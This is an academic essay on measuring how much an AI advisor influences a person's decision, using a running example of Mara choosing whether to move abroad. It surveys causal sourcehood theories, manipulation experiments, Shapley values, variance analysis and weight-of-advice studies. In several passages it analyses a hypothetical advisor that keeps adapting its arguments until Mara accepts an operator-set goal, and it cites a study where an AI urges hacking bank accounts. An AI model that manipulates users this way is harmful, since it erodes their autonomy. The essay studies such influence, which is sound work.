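### When the two conditions disagree

Tierney and Glick's main objection is that reliability and stability can favour different causes. Suppose a mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday evening and does so. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause because she could have chosen another method or day, and each choice would have predicted a different murder, while the boss could decide only whether to hire someone and whom. But the boss's decision is the more stable cause because an assassin who kills for practice might stay at home if it rained or she had a cold. An assassin with orders would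 go anyway, and if she failed, the boss could hire another.

The theory does not specify how to weigh the two conditions, and Tierney and Glick find a problem with each way of repairing it:

- If a source must win on both, the murder has no source, and neither the boss nor the assassin is responsible for it.
- If winning or tying on one is enough, both of them are sources. But so is Manny, who ties with Diana on reliability, and the difference between him and Danny disappears.
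- If reliability takes priority, only the assassin is responsible. If stability does, only the boss is, and a distracted driver could escape blame for a crash because a pothole was the more stable cause.
- If being a source comes in degrees, the boss and the assassin can both be sources. But Danny's and Manny's decisions have equally strong links to their thefts, so the two men come out equally responsible.

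A defender might count the boss's orders as part of the assassin's state of mind, which would make her decision as stable as his. She would then count overall as the causal source, and the boss would escape blame. Tierney and Glick add that choosing the variables this way is circular if it relies on a prior view of who acted freely.

In a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue that determinism does not make perfect prediction possible in any world with laws like ours. If so, determinism alone could not give Diana her foresight. De Marco and Cyr respond that a manipulator does not need perfect prediction, since people carry out long-range plans without it. They seem right, and this matters for advisors, which can steer someone without foreseeing her whole life. But the dispute about prediction doesn't help us weigh reliability against stability.

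The best reply is probably to accept degrees, as Deery and Nahmias's original paper suggested, and to concede that Manny is as much a source of his theft as Danny is of his. This gives up Deery and Nahmias's argument about free will. A marker of outside influence would be less affected, because it could still show that Diana is a stronger source than Manny. Tierney and Glick themselves think the theory is useful for deciding where to intervene. For example, filling the pothole may be the best way to prevent crashes, even though nobody blames the pothole.

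### What ordinary people judge

*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments with 480 online participants each. Every participant read one version of one of six stories. In one story, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, and he deliberately knocks over the table, killing a man. In the comparison version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman, who would rather kill someone than be scalded, does the same thing. Participants rated each party's moral responsibility, free will, blame and causal role from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the four ratings.

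Across the six stories, people in the businessman's position scored 3.52 when someone had manipulated them and 5.74 when an animal, object or robot had set events off. The other experiments looked for the feature that made the difference:

- It made no significant difference whether the party who started the chain was human, acted deliberately, or foresaw the second person's action.
- Intending the second person's action lowered that person's rating slightly, from 4.93 to 4.53.
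- Intending the death as well lowered it from 5.44 to 4.87, when the second person also intended it.
- Bypassing the second person's normal reasoning had the largest effect. In the last experiment the tourist always planned for the businessman to kill Cedric. People who killed after a drug or similar means had changed their desires scored 3.63, and those whose surroundings the planner had merely altered scored 5.42.

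Murray and Lombrozo attribute the results to robustness. Someone who intends an outcome will find another way if the first fails, so the outcome depends more on her and less on others. That fits Deery and Nahmias's theory, but the stories allow a different explanation. De Marco and Cyr point out that the drugged businessman acquires a new desire to kill, whereas the other businessman was already willing to kill to avoid being scalded. The stories in the last experiment differ in the same way, so participants may have been reacting to how much someone had changed the businessman.

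An advisor that gives Mara arguments is more like the tourist who alters the surroundings than the one who uses a drug. If these judgements also apply to her case, most people would still hold her largely responsible, even if the advisor had planned her acceptance from the start.

Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020) studied robustness itself in *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*. They call an action robust if it would bring about its result under many background circumstances. Robust actions usually succeed more often too, so the researchers had to separate robustness from the chance of success. In one experiment, 20 students read about job candidates facing an exam on one of two topics. A candidate who spent three days on both topics had a 50 per cent chance of passing whichever came up. One who spent the three days on a single topic had a 70 per cent chance if it came up and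 30 per cent if it didn't. If the topics are equally likely, both candidates have the same overall chance, but the first candidate's chance doesn't depend on which topic comes up. Five days of study raised the chances without changing this pattern.

All the candidates in the main comparison passed. Participants rated the responsibility of those who had studied both topics at 69.82 out of 100, compared with 52.80 for those who had studied only the topic that came up. Similarly, in an earlier experiment with animated free kicks, participants gave more credit for a goal to players who bent the ball around the defensive wall than to players with the same success rate who shot straight at it and relied on a gap opening.

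The researchers repeated the exam experiment with 60 students, asking half how responsible each candidate was and the other half how much studying had caused the result. As before, studying both topics raised the responsibility ratings, but it lowered the causal ratings from 76.36 to 63.61. Grinfeld and colleagues suggest that people judge responsibility from what the candidate knew beforehand, and causation from what came up in the exam.

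Anyone measuring an AI's influence by asking people about it would have to allow for this. People could rank the same two advisors one way when asked "How much did the advisor cause Mara's decision?" and the opposite way when asked "How responsible is the advisor for it?" These samples were small, though, and the participants judged people's responsibility for their own results, not an advisor's influence on someone else.

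### Two advisors for Mara

Suppose one advisor tells Mara once that she should take the job because the salary would pay for monthly flights home. Another has the aim of getting her to accept, and it keeps changing its arguments until she does. On the actual evening, both send the same opening message and she accepts. We can stipulate what would have happened otherwise:

| Circumstance | Advisor that states its view once | Advisor that keeps adapting |
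|---|---|---|
| As things were | Mara accepts | Mara accepts |
| Her sister rings in tears | She declines | It suggests longer visits, and she accepts |
| Rents are much higher than expected | She declines | It turns to her career, and she accepts |
| She skims the message and forgets it | She declines | It raises the offer again, and she accepts |

The adapting advisor is the more stable cause because its aim predicts her acceptance in all four rows. It may also be more reliable. If its operator gave it the aim of getting her to request a six-month trial posting, it could keep trying to influence her until she did, whereas a single suggestion might not be enough. De Marco and Cyr similarly say that the theory can plausibly distinguish a friend's passing suggestion from the work of a manipulator with robust abilities.

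To be the causal source, the advisor must also outdo Mara's own decision-making. If the advisor speaks only once, she probably remains the source, because if she changed her mind on Wednesday, she would decline the job regardless of what it had said on Monday. The adapting advisor would persuade her again by Friday, so its aim predicts what she signs better than her own decision on any one day does. But Mara also chooses her start date, her flat and the terms she asks for, just as the assassin chose the method and the day. If the outcome includes those details, she may score higher on reliability while the advisor scores higher on stability, and the theory then gives no verdict. Two assessors who agree on the facts could therefore disagree about the source because one describes the outcome as "accepts the job" and the other as "accepts the job from March, with a flat near the office".

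A robust influence also doesn't always mean a loss of autonomy. Checking Mara follows her advisor on money and work in all sorts of moods and weather, so its recommendation is a very stable cause of her decisions. To tell her apart from Steered Mara, an assessor would have to vary facts that ought to matter, such as the advisor's record. The definition counts only "relevant" changes in the background, so someone has to decide which facts ought to matter to Mara.

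The adapting advisor also raises a problem about arguments that it has available but never uses. De Marco and Cyr discuss a type of case due to Frankfurt, in which a neuroscientist monitors a man and will intervene if he is about to make a choice the neuroscientist doesn't want. The man makes the desired choice unaided, and many philosophers hold him responsible for it. Similarly, if Mara accepts after the opening message, the advisor's other arguments play no part in her decision. They make its influence more robust without making her actual reasoning any worse, so a marker based on robustness could raise a false alarm.

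It could also miss real manipulation. De Marco and Cyr imagine an incompetent surgeon who tries to turn a kind woman into a killer, succeeds by luck, and fails with every later patient. The surgeon's plan is a fragile cause, so the theory counts the woman as the source of the killing, although his interference seems to excuse her. A clumsy advisor that happens to find Mara's one weak spot would go undetected for the same reason.

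Even where the theory ranks the causes, it gives no percentage. Suppose an assessor lists ten circumstances and finds that the advisor's aim predicts what Mara signs in eight of them, and that her own first decision predicts it in five of those eight. Dividing 8 by 13 would give the advisor 62 per cent. If the assessor then splits one circumstance where only the advisor's aim is a good predictor, "her sister rings", into calls on four different days, the counts become 11 and 5. The advisor's figure rises to 69 per cent, though its influence hasn't changed. The order stays the same because the advisor's aim is a good predictor in every circumstance where Mara's decision is one. If the two sets of circumstances only partly overlapped, even the order could depend on how the assessor counted.

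Tierney and Glick consider but reject a rule that degrees of sourcehood must add up to 1. The rule conflicts with verdicts like Frankfurt's on the two light switches, and Torek remarks that responsibility typically multiplies when people act together. Ordinary judgements do not seem to follow the rule either. When Murray and Lombrozo's planners altered only the surroundings, participants rated the planner at 5.90 and the killer at 5.42, both well above the midpoint of the scale. A fixed total would also mean that any new cause, however slight, reduced the share of the others, so Mara would become less the source of her own decision each time a friend wished her luck with the move.

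## The bricklayers example and whether an effect can be divided among its causes

If two men build a wall by each laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. We can't do this if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, because neither would have built any wall alone, and comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. The geneticist Richard Lewontin uses these two walls in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974) to argue that if causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign quantities to the causes of a single event. For example, a plant needs both water and fertiliser, so nobody can say what proportion of its height came from each.

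Calculating an AI share treats Mara's decision like the first wall, but her decision is like the second wall if the advice worked only in combination with something in Mara.

### Dividing variation instead

Scientists often respond by changing the question. They cannot say how much of one man's height comes from his genes, but they can ask how much of the variation in height across a population goes with variation in genes. The standard technique, analysis of variance, writes one individual's departure from the average as a sum:

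Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Here Y is the individual's height and μ is the population average. G is the average height of everyone with the same genes, and E is the average height of everyone in the same environment. GE is the part that comes from the particular combination of genes and environment, and e covers measurement error and chance. If genes and environments are unrelated, averaging the square of each term over the population gives that term's share of the total variation.

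Lewontin objects that this sum describes only one population at one time. Suppose one genotype does better in the cold and another in the heat. In a population that lives mostly in the cold, the analysis will show a strong effect of genes and very little interaction. Over the full range of temperatures, neither genotype is better on average and the interaction is strong. Lewontin thinks the right thing to study is the norm of reaction, a table giving the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. When he plotted the survival of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, many of the lines for different genotypes crossed.

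A low genetic share can therefore mean that genes hardly matter, or only that everyone in the population has the same ones. Even when genes account for all the variation in a trait, a simple change of environment may transform it, which is why some inherited metabolic disorders can be treated.

Lewontin allows one exception, when the effects of genes and environment are additive, meaning that the difference between any two genotypes is the same in every environment. The analysis then correctly shows how genes and environment act, whatever the make-up of the population.

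Even additive effects aren't always shares of a whole. The philosopher Elliott Sober (1988) used forces in physics as an example where the division makes sense. Gravity and an electric field may both act on a particle, and each force has a definite size whether or not the other is present. Genes have no such separate effect on a plant's height, because without any environment there is no plant. But we can still ask what difference one set of genes makes compared with another. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, quote Sober's view that a cause's contribution and the difference it makes "seem to be one and the same issue". If so, a cause's contribution is always relative to some alternative.

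Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, builds that comparison into a formula for the strength of a cause:

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

E is the level of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, and C₀ is the baseline level. W stands for the background conditions, which stay the same in both terms.

In Northcott's invented example, plants average 80, 50 or 20 units in height with expensive, average or cheap fertiliser, and 55, 50 or 45 units depending on their breed. Analysis of variance gives fertiliser a score of 5,400 and breed a score of 150. But suppose a farmer currently uses the three fertilisers and the three breeds in equal proportions. Planting only the best breed would add 5 units to the average height. Giving the expensive fertiliser to 40 per cent of the plants instead of a third would add only 3, so a farmer choosing between these two options should change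 the breed.

Northcott also disagrees with Lewontin about single cases, and thinks we can say how much the expensive fertiliser added to one plant's height as long as we name the alternative. The puzzle about genes and environment arises because people compare each, without saying so, with its complete absence, and on that comparison each accounts for the plant's entire height.

### Mara's decision in numbers

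We can model Mara's decision with three yes-or-no variables. A is 1 if the AI recommends accepting the job, P is 1 if she already leans towards it, and D is 1 if she accepts. She accepts exactly when A and P are both 1, so D = A × P. In the actual case, all three are 1.

The but-for test is whether the outcome would have occurred without a given cause. D would have been 0 if either the recommendation or the leaning had been absent, so Northcott's formula gives each cause a strength of 1. Northcott obtains a relative measure by dividing this strength by the level of the effect, which gives 100 per cent for each cause.

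Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extend this kind of test to cases where no single cause is decisive. Every vote for the winner is critical in an election won 6–5, but no single vote is critical in one won 11–0. A cause that becomes critical only after at least k other changes has a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1). Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, applies this to the 11–0 case. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became critical, so each voter's degree is one-sixth. Both of Mara's causes are already critical, so each has a degree of 1. If two AI advisors had recommended the job and either recommendation would have been enough, each would have a degree of one half. These degrees are not shares of the effect, because they need not add up to 1.

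Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame also accounts for what an agent knows, by averaging the agent's responsibility over the situations the agent considers possible. If only one of ten marksmen has a live bullet and none of them knows who has it, the one who fired it has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 0.1. Similarly, an operator who knew only that nine in ten users lean towards such offers would have a degree of blame of 0.9 for Mara's acceptance.

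Shapley values, which come from game theory, do add up to the whole. To divide a team's winnings, one imagines the members joining one at a time and averages what each adds over all possible orders. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the collective behaviour of several agents, gives the formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ Y(S ∪ {i}) − Y(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out member i. N is the number of members, and Y(S) is the outcome when only the members of S are active. Mara's case has two members, the recommendation and the leaning, and four outcomes to look up:

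- With neither, D is 0.
- With only the recommendation, D is 0.
- With only the leaning, D is 0.
- With both, D is 1.

Whichever of the recommendation and the leaning is added first contributes 0, and the other then contributes 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each a contribution of one half.

The halves come from two rules of the method. The credits must add up to the total effect, and causes that play the same part must get equal credit. Any two causes that are both needed therefore get half each. If the assessor adds the employer's offer as a third necessary cause, the AI's share drops to a third.

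Analysis of variance needs more than one decision, because a single decision has no variation. Suppose there are 100 similar occasions. The AI recommends accepting on 50 of them, Mara leans towards accepting on 90, and the two are unrelated. She accepts on 45, and the variance of D is 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.2475. It divides as follows:

- **Recommendation:** Mara accepts 90 per cent of the time when the AI recommends it and never otherwise. Both rates are 45 points from her average, which gives a variance of 0.45², or 0.2025. That is 82 per cent of the total.
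- **Leaning:** She accepts 50 per cent of the time when she leans towards a job and never otherwise. Weighting the squared distances by how often each case occurs gives 0.0225, or 9 per cent.
- **Interaction:** The remaining 0.0225, another 9 per cent, belongs to neither cause alone.

If the frequencies are swapped, the AI recommends accepting on 90 occasions and Mara leans that way on 50. She still accepts on 45 occasions by the same rule, and nothing about the actual occasion has changed. But the AI's share falls from 82 to 9 per cent, and the share for her leaning rises to 82 per cent.

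Lewontin's point about uniform populations is worrying here. If the AI recommends accepting every job offer, its variance share is zero, even though Mara would never have accepted one without it. An advisor that distinguishes good offers from bad gets a higher score. As a marker of eroded autonomy, the variance share would therefore miss the first advisor and could wrongly flag the second.

Lewontin also warns that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. If Mara leaned towards every job while the AI still recommended half of them, her leaning would no longer vary, but the variance of her decisions would rise from 0.2475 to 0.25.

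Beebee and Kaiserman use probabilities in another way, following a theory that Kaiserman defended earlier. They hold that causes bring about an effect together, as two authors write a book together, and that we can ask how close each came to being enough by itself. Each cause's degree of contribution is the probability of the effect given that cause and the background conditions, divided by the sum of these probabilities for all the causes. In their example, a drunk driver crashes in a rainstorm. If the probability of a crash was 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9/1.1, or 82 per cent, and the rain 18 per cent. If Mara's frequencies serve as probabilities, she accepts with probability 0.9 given the AI's recommendation and 0.5 given the leaning. The AI's contribution is then 0.9/1.4, or 64 per cent. After the swap it is 36 per cent.

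Shapley values also depend on frequencies if the assessor averages over a missing cause instead of setting it to 0. Someone who knew neither A nor P would give Mara a 0.45 probability of accepting. Learning only that the AI had recommended accepting would raise the probability to 0.9, learning only of her leaning would raise it to 0.5, and learning both would raise it to 1. Averaged over the two orders in which these facts could be learned, the recommendation accounts for 0.475 of the total rise of 0.55, or 86 per cent.

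| Measure | AI | Leaning | AI after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for effect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, missing causes set to 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shapley value, missing causes averaged | 86% | 14% | 14% |
| Beebee and Kaiserman's contribution | 64% | 36% | 36% |
| Variance share (9% interaction) | 82% | 9% | 9% |

A share based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, would depend on the frequencies too. *Measuring causal specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) shows that its information-based measure of a cause is not well defined without a probability for each of the cause's possible states.

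All of these figures would be the same for Checking Mara and Steered Mara if both followed the rule D = A × P with the same frequencies.

### Whether causes have degrees at all

Carolina Sartorio argues in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* that when measures of causal contribution disagree, there is no right one to find. Two plausible criteria are how close a cause came to being sufficient for its effect and how close it came to being necessary. Sartorio imagines a bean dish in which any beans would do but only cilantro gives the right taste. The beans do better on sufficiency because there are more of them, and the cilantro does better on necessity because nothing could replace it. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which contributed more and concludes that degrees of causation are an illusion.

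Mara's advisor could be like the beans. Suppose it supplies nine of the ten arguments that persuade her, and her former colleague would have supplied the same nine if the advisor hadn't. The tenth, that their mother wants Mara to go, comes from her sister, and nobody else could have told her that. The advisor contributed more of the case for going, but the sister's contribution was harder to replace.

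Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, replies that criteria for something often conflict without showing that the thing is an illusion. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which actions are right, but hardly anyone concludes that no action is right. Demirtas also offers cases where degrees seem obvious. If a tank needs ten gallons of water, and Suzy pours in seven and Timmy three, both contributions are necessary and neither is sufficient, yet Suzy contributed more. That seems correct, but the tank resembles Lewontin's first wall because there are gallons to count, whereas no part of Mara's acceptance came from the AI alone. Joshua Goh (2023), in *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, also argues that Sartorio has given too little support for treating the appearance as an illusion.

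One response is to choose a measure that suits its purpose. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, want a measure that fits judgements of responsibility. In one of their cases, it takes ten units of a chemical to wipe out a species of fish in a river. One company dumps nine units and another dumps one. Both companies' dumping was necessary, but the first company seems more responsible, which favours a measure based on sufficiency.

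They also reject the idea that every outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to share out, which Kaiserman calls the "pie fallacy". Tierney and Glick rejected a similar rule for degrees of sourcehood, but an AI share is by definition a portion of a fixed total. An operator could therefore lower its own share by arranging for a second company's assistant to repeat the advice, even if its own system sent Mara exactly the same messages.

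Helen Beebee, who helped set out the theory of contribution in 2020, later joined the sceptics. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) use their own joint work as an example. They imagine that one author had the idea without which the paper might not exist, another put in the most hours on work that anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. To say who contributed most, one first has to ask "most what?", and they think that answering "most causing" doesn't help.

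They also argue that degrees of causation are an unnecessary step. If an AI counts as more of a cause because it raised the probability of acceptance more, an assessor can report the change in probability and treat causation as all-or-nothing. This would be an improvement in Mara's case, because "She would have accepted with probability 0.2 without the advice" is more informative than "the AI share was 64 per cent" and includes the baseline.

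Their other argument is that nobody can combine the rival measures into one overall ranking. It borrows a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow, with causes as the candidates and measures as the voters. With three or more causes, no method can turn every possible set of rankings into a single complete ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If every measure ranks one cause above another, so does the overall ranking.
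- The order of two causes doesn't depend on how either compares with a third.
- No single measure always decides the result.

Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only rankings. Someone with numerical scores on a common scale could average them, but would then have to defend the scale and the weights.

Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, accept that the measures conflict but argue that they are still useful. Suppose a person with diabetes has low blood glucose one morning, and her insulin dose, her breakfast and the previous day's exercise all contributed. To avoid a repeat, she needs to know which contributed most. Nutrition researchers score diets in several incompatible ways but still agree that a poor diet causes chronic disease.

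Illari and colleagues also dispute the sceptics' reading of psychological experiments. Baron and colleagues suggest that people who give a cause a middling rating may only be unsure whether it was a cause. Illari and colleagues reply that in the same research Baron and colleagues cite, some participants were 100 per cent confident that a cause was weak.

One of their findings applies directly to Mara's model. If winning a prize requires both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six as more of a cause because it was less likely. Mara's acceptance also required two things, so people would probably give the AI more credit than her leaning when it recommends only half the jobs, and less after the swap. When either cause alone would be enough, people give more credit to the more likely one.

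People's ratings may also depend on whether the cause is human. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment with pairs of stories in which a human and an AI swap roles. In one story, an AI tells a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the person does. In another, the AI asks only for money, and the person decides to hack the banks. Participants judged the human more causal and more to blame than an AI in the same role. If that holds for advice, people would rate Mara's AI advisor as less of a cause than a human who gave her the same advice.

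Illari and colleagues seem right that someone deciding what to change can work with several measures. If Mara wants to depend less on the advisor, she can use whichever measure best predicts the result of a change. But Illari and colleagues agree with the sceptics that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. A threshold for when autonomy counts as eroded likewise needs a justification from outside the measure. An assessor who reports that an AI made 64 per cent of Mara's decision needs a reason to prefer that figure to 50 or 82.

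### Methods built for decisions shared with AI

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, choose their baseline in advance. They compare a system in which people make every decision with one in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. The blameworthiness of using the mixed system is the amount by which it raises the probability of a bad outcome:

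δ = max{0, P(bad outcome | mixed system) − P(bad outcome | people only)}

If the mixed system misgraded 8 essays in 100 and human graders misgraded 5, the figure would be 0.03. The paper then discounts this figure if the AI saves money or time. The paper objects to Shapley values because they can put more blame on whoever contributes more to the task.

In this framework, responsibility for a single error depends on whether people alone would also have made it. If not, the error was avoidable, and the AI shares responsibility with whoever designed the rule for referring cases to people. If people would have made it anyway, the person who decided is responsible, provided the AI referred the case. If the AI kept the case, the AI and the rule's designer are responsible, even though a referral wouldn't have prevented the error. That last judgment rests on a standard for how a responsible AI should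 behave, so the framework can't measure causal influence. It also applies only to bad outcomes, and Mara's move may turn out well.

Later work still uses counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns responsibility to individual agents in systems where outcomes depend partly on chance. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses "actual causality", which varies a possible cause while holding fixed some of what actually happened. The paper criticises SHAP, a popular tool that uses Shapley values to explain a model's predictions. In its example, SHAP tends to split responsibility roughly evenly between a woman's gender and her credit, regardless of which one actually caused the outcome in her case.

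A Shapley calculation can be wrong in a similar way about the former colleague who would have given Mara the same advice if the AI had not. If the assessor counts both as available advisors, either of whom would have been enough, each gets half the credit. Under actual causality, the assessor can hold fixed the fact that Mara never phoned the colleague and then remove the AI's advice. In that case Mara declines, so the AI's advice was a cause of her decision and the colleague's unspoken advice was not.

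### Choices that come before the number

An assessor has to choose a baseline before calculating the AI's Shapley share of Mara's decision. In the model, A = 0 could mean that the advisor says nothing or that it recommends declining. If Mara would have followed her own leaning had the advisor said nothing, the AI's share is zero when the baseline is silence and one half when the baseline is advice to decline.

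Measures that use frequencies also require choosing a population. The 100 occasions could be Mara's own decisions or those of 100 people with similar offers, and frequencies may differ greatly between the two sets of decisions. The calculation assumed that the recommendations were unrelated to her leanings. If the advisor always repeated what she already thought, recommendations and leanings would vary together, and either could account for all the variation in her decisions. An analysis of variance could not then divide that variation between them.

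The interaction accounts for another 9 per cent of the variance. An assessor could leave it unassigned, split it equally, or give it all to the AI on the ground that the advisor fitted its argument to Mara's leaning. The AI's share would then be 82, 86 or 91 per cent respectively.

The assessor must also decide how far back to trace each cause. Lewontin describes a chain in which genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and the victims earn less. In an analysis of variance, economic success would simply count as heritable.

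Suppose Mara leans towards the job only because the advisor kept praising life abroad and because she has loved travelling since childhood. If the assessor doesn't trace her leaning back to its causes, the AI's Shapley share is one half. Tracing it back gives three necessary causes with a third each, and two of them belong to the AI, so its share rises to two thirds. But if the assessor counts the advisor as a single cause of both the leaning and the recommendation, the share returns to one half. Tracing the recommendation back could reduce the share further, since the advisor based its recommendation on figures that Mara typed in.

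The legal philosopher Michael Moore has proposed that a cause weakens with every link in the causal chain. By this measure, today's recommendation would count for more than last year's remarks. But Demirtas notes that an early cause may be strong enough to outweigh a recent one even after weakening, and the advisor had a year to repeat its remarks.

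## Estimation experiments and the weight of advice

Psychologists usually study advice by asking people to estimate a number, such as a date or a price, because they can then measure how far the advice moved each person. The standard design is the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" is the person who decides:

1. The judge makes a first estimate alone.
2. The judge sees an estimate from an advisor.
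3. The judge gives a final estimate, which may be the same as the first.

The weight of advice is the distance the judge moved, divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose Mara guesses that a monthly travel pass abroad costs 100 euros, the advisor says 140, and she settles on 130. She has moved 30 of the 40 euros between her guess and the advisor's, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if she had kept her own figure and 1 if she had adopted the advisor's.

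Assigning the AI a share makes more sense here than it did for the decision to move abroad. Mara's final figure of 130 is a quarter of her first estimate (25) plus three quarters of the advice (105), so the two contributions add up like the bricks in Lewontin's first wall.

### How much weight people give to advice

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked students for the dates of historical events and then showed them other people's answers. The students gave more weight to their own estimates than to the advice, a pattern psychologists call egocentric discounting. Yaniv and Kleinberger attribute it to people knowing the reasons behind their own answers but not those behind someone else's. A 2023 meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues put the average weight of advice at about 0.39.

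Whether 0.39 is too low depends on how good the advice is. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a person who weights her own belief and the advice by how precise she thinks each is. Let r be her average squared error divided by the advisor's. If their errors are unrelated, she should give the advice a weight of r/(1 + r). That is 0.5 for an advisor as accurate as she is. If her errors are typically twice as large as the advisor's, r is 4 and the weight should be 0.8.

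A weight of 0.8 could therefore come from good judgement or from flattery, and researchers can help separate the two by varying the quality of the advisor's reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the badly justified advice, which suggests that many were weighing the reasons rather than simply deferring.

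The best-known work on advice from algorithms predates chatbots. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked about 200 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among those who thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people. People who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

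In a more recent experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri, 69 people on a university course played city managers and forecast things like the number of applications to a grant programme. The advice was labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and the average weights were 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44 respectively. These are close to the meta-analysis result and give no evidence that people treat AI advice very differently from human advice. But each label went with different tasks, in the same order for everyone, so the small differences may come from the tasks or their order rather than the labels.

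In both experiments the researchers chose the numbers given as advice, and only the label attributed them to an algorithm or an AI. This separates people's attitude to AI from the quality of its advice, but a real chatbot also gives reasons, asks questions and answers objections. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. Participants decided how much money to donate to charity after chatting with a language model, after chatting with another person, or without advice. Donations did not differ between the three conditions.

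When the researchers asked the same language model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but its conversations did not shift the average donation towards that answer. The advice could still have moved people in opposite directions, which the average would hide. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer a large influence from a model's strong opinion or from people's enjoyment of talking to it.

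### Agreement, switching and delegation

Many decisions have no scale to move along. Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025), in *Guidance Source Matters*, list three measures that researchers use when people choose between options:

- Agreement is how often a person's answer is the same as the AI's.
- The switch fraction is how often a person changes her answer completely to match the AI's.
- Delegation is how often a person lets the AI make the decision outright.

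Suppose Mara answers 100 yes-or-no questions and the advisor's answers match hers on 70 of them. She then sees its answers and changes her mind on 12 of the other 30. She ends up agreeing with the advisor on 82 per cent of the questions, but she already agreed with it on 70 per cent before seeing any advice. Her switch fraction is 12 per cent of all the questions, or 40 per cent of those on which they first disagreed. Anyone comparing switch fractions across studies needs to know which of these each study reports.

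A person's agreement with an AI therefore does not show how its advice affected them, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. They also distinguish sequential experiments, in which people answer before they see the advice, from concurrent ones, in which the advice is on the screen from the start. Four of the 22 used the concurrent design. It resembles the way most people use a chatbot, but without a first answer, researchers cannot measure whether people switched answers or how much weight they gave the advice.

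These measures don't suit some tasks. Narechania and colleagues asked people to choose which columns of an unfamiliar dataset to use in a business report, and let them request up to ten suggestions. There was no correct number of columns, so the researchers had to devise new measures. All participants who could request suggestions drew on the same mix of seven relevant and three irrelevant ones. Those who believed the suggestions came from an AI reported more benefit and more regret afterwards. Counting accepted suggestions would not have revealed the regret, and regret may be a better sign of whether people felt the decision was their own.

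For a single yes-or-no decision like Mara's, the switch fraction can only be 0 or 1. She switched if she first leaned towards staying and then accepted the job, but not if a year of conversation had already made her lean towards accepting it.

### Where the weight of advice breaks down

The same difficulty affects numerical estimates. If Mara's first guess is 140 and the advisor also says 140, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is undefined even though the advice may have made her more confident. A small difference between her guess and the advice can also make the weight very large. If she guesses 100, hears 101 and settles on 103 after checking a website, the weight is 3. If she moves away from the advice, the weight is negative.

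Researchers usually handle such cases with fixed rules. Liu and Sinchaisri left out rounds in which the advice was within five units of the first forecast, and counted weights below 0 as 0 and weights above 1 as 1. These rules are sensible, but the first removes the occasions when a person and an AI already agree, which may be most occasions for someone who has used the same advisor for a year.

An average weight may also differ from every individual's weight. *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (Soll and Larrick, 2009) found that people tend to keep their own estimate, adopt the advisor's or take the midpoint. If four people in ten ignore the advice, four take the midpoint and two adopt the advice entirely, the average weight is 0.4, although each person's weight is 0, 0.5 or 1.

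Liu and Sinchaisri found a similar split in whether people ask for advice at all. In some rounds, participants had to type a code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation. In the two rounds with four-character codes, they saw it about half the time. If all 69 participants had been equally likely to see it, about 34 would have seen it in exactly one of those rounds. Only 12 did, while 28 saw it in neither and 29 in both. A measure of Mara's dependence would need to include how often she consults the advisor as well as how far she moves when she does.

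### Regression weights

Tobias Rebholz and Mandy Hütter, working with Marco Biella, proposed replacing the ratio with a regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best predict people's final estimates:

final = w₀ × first + w₁ × advice + error

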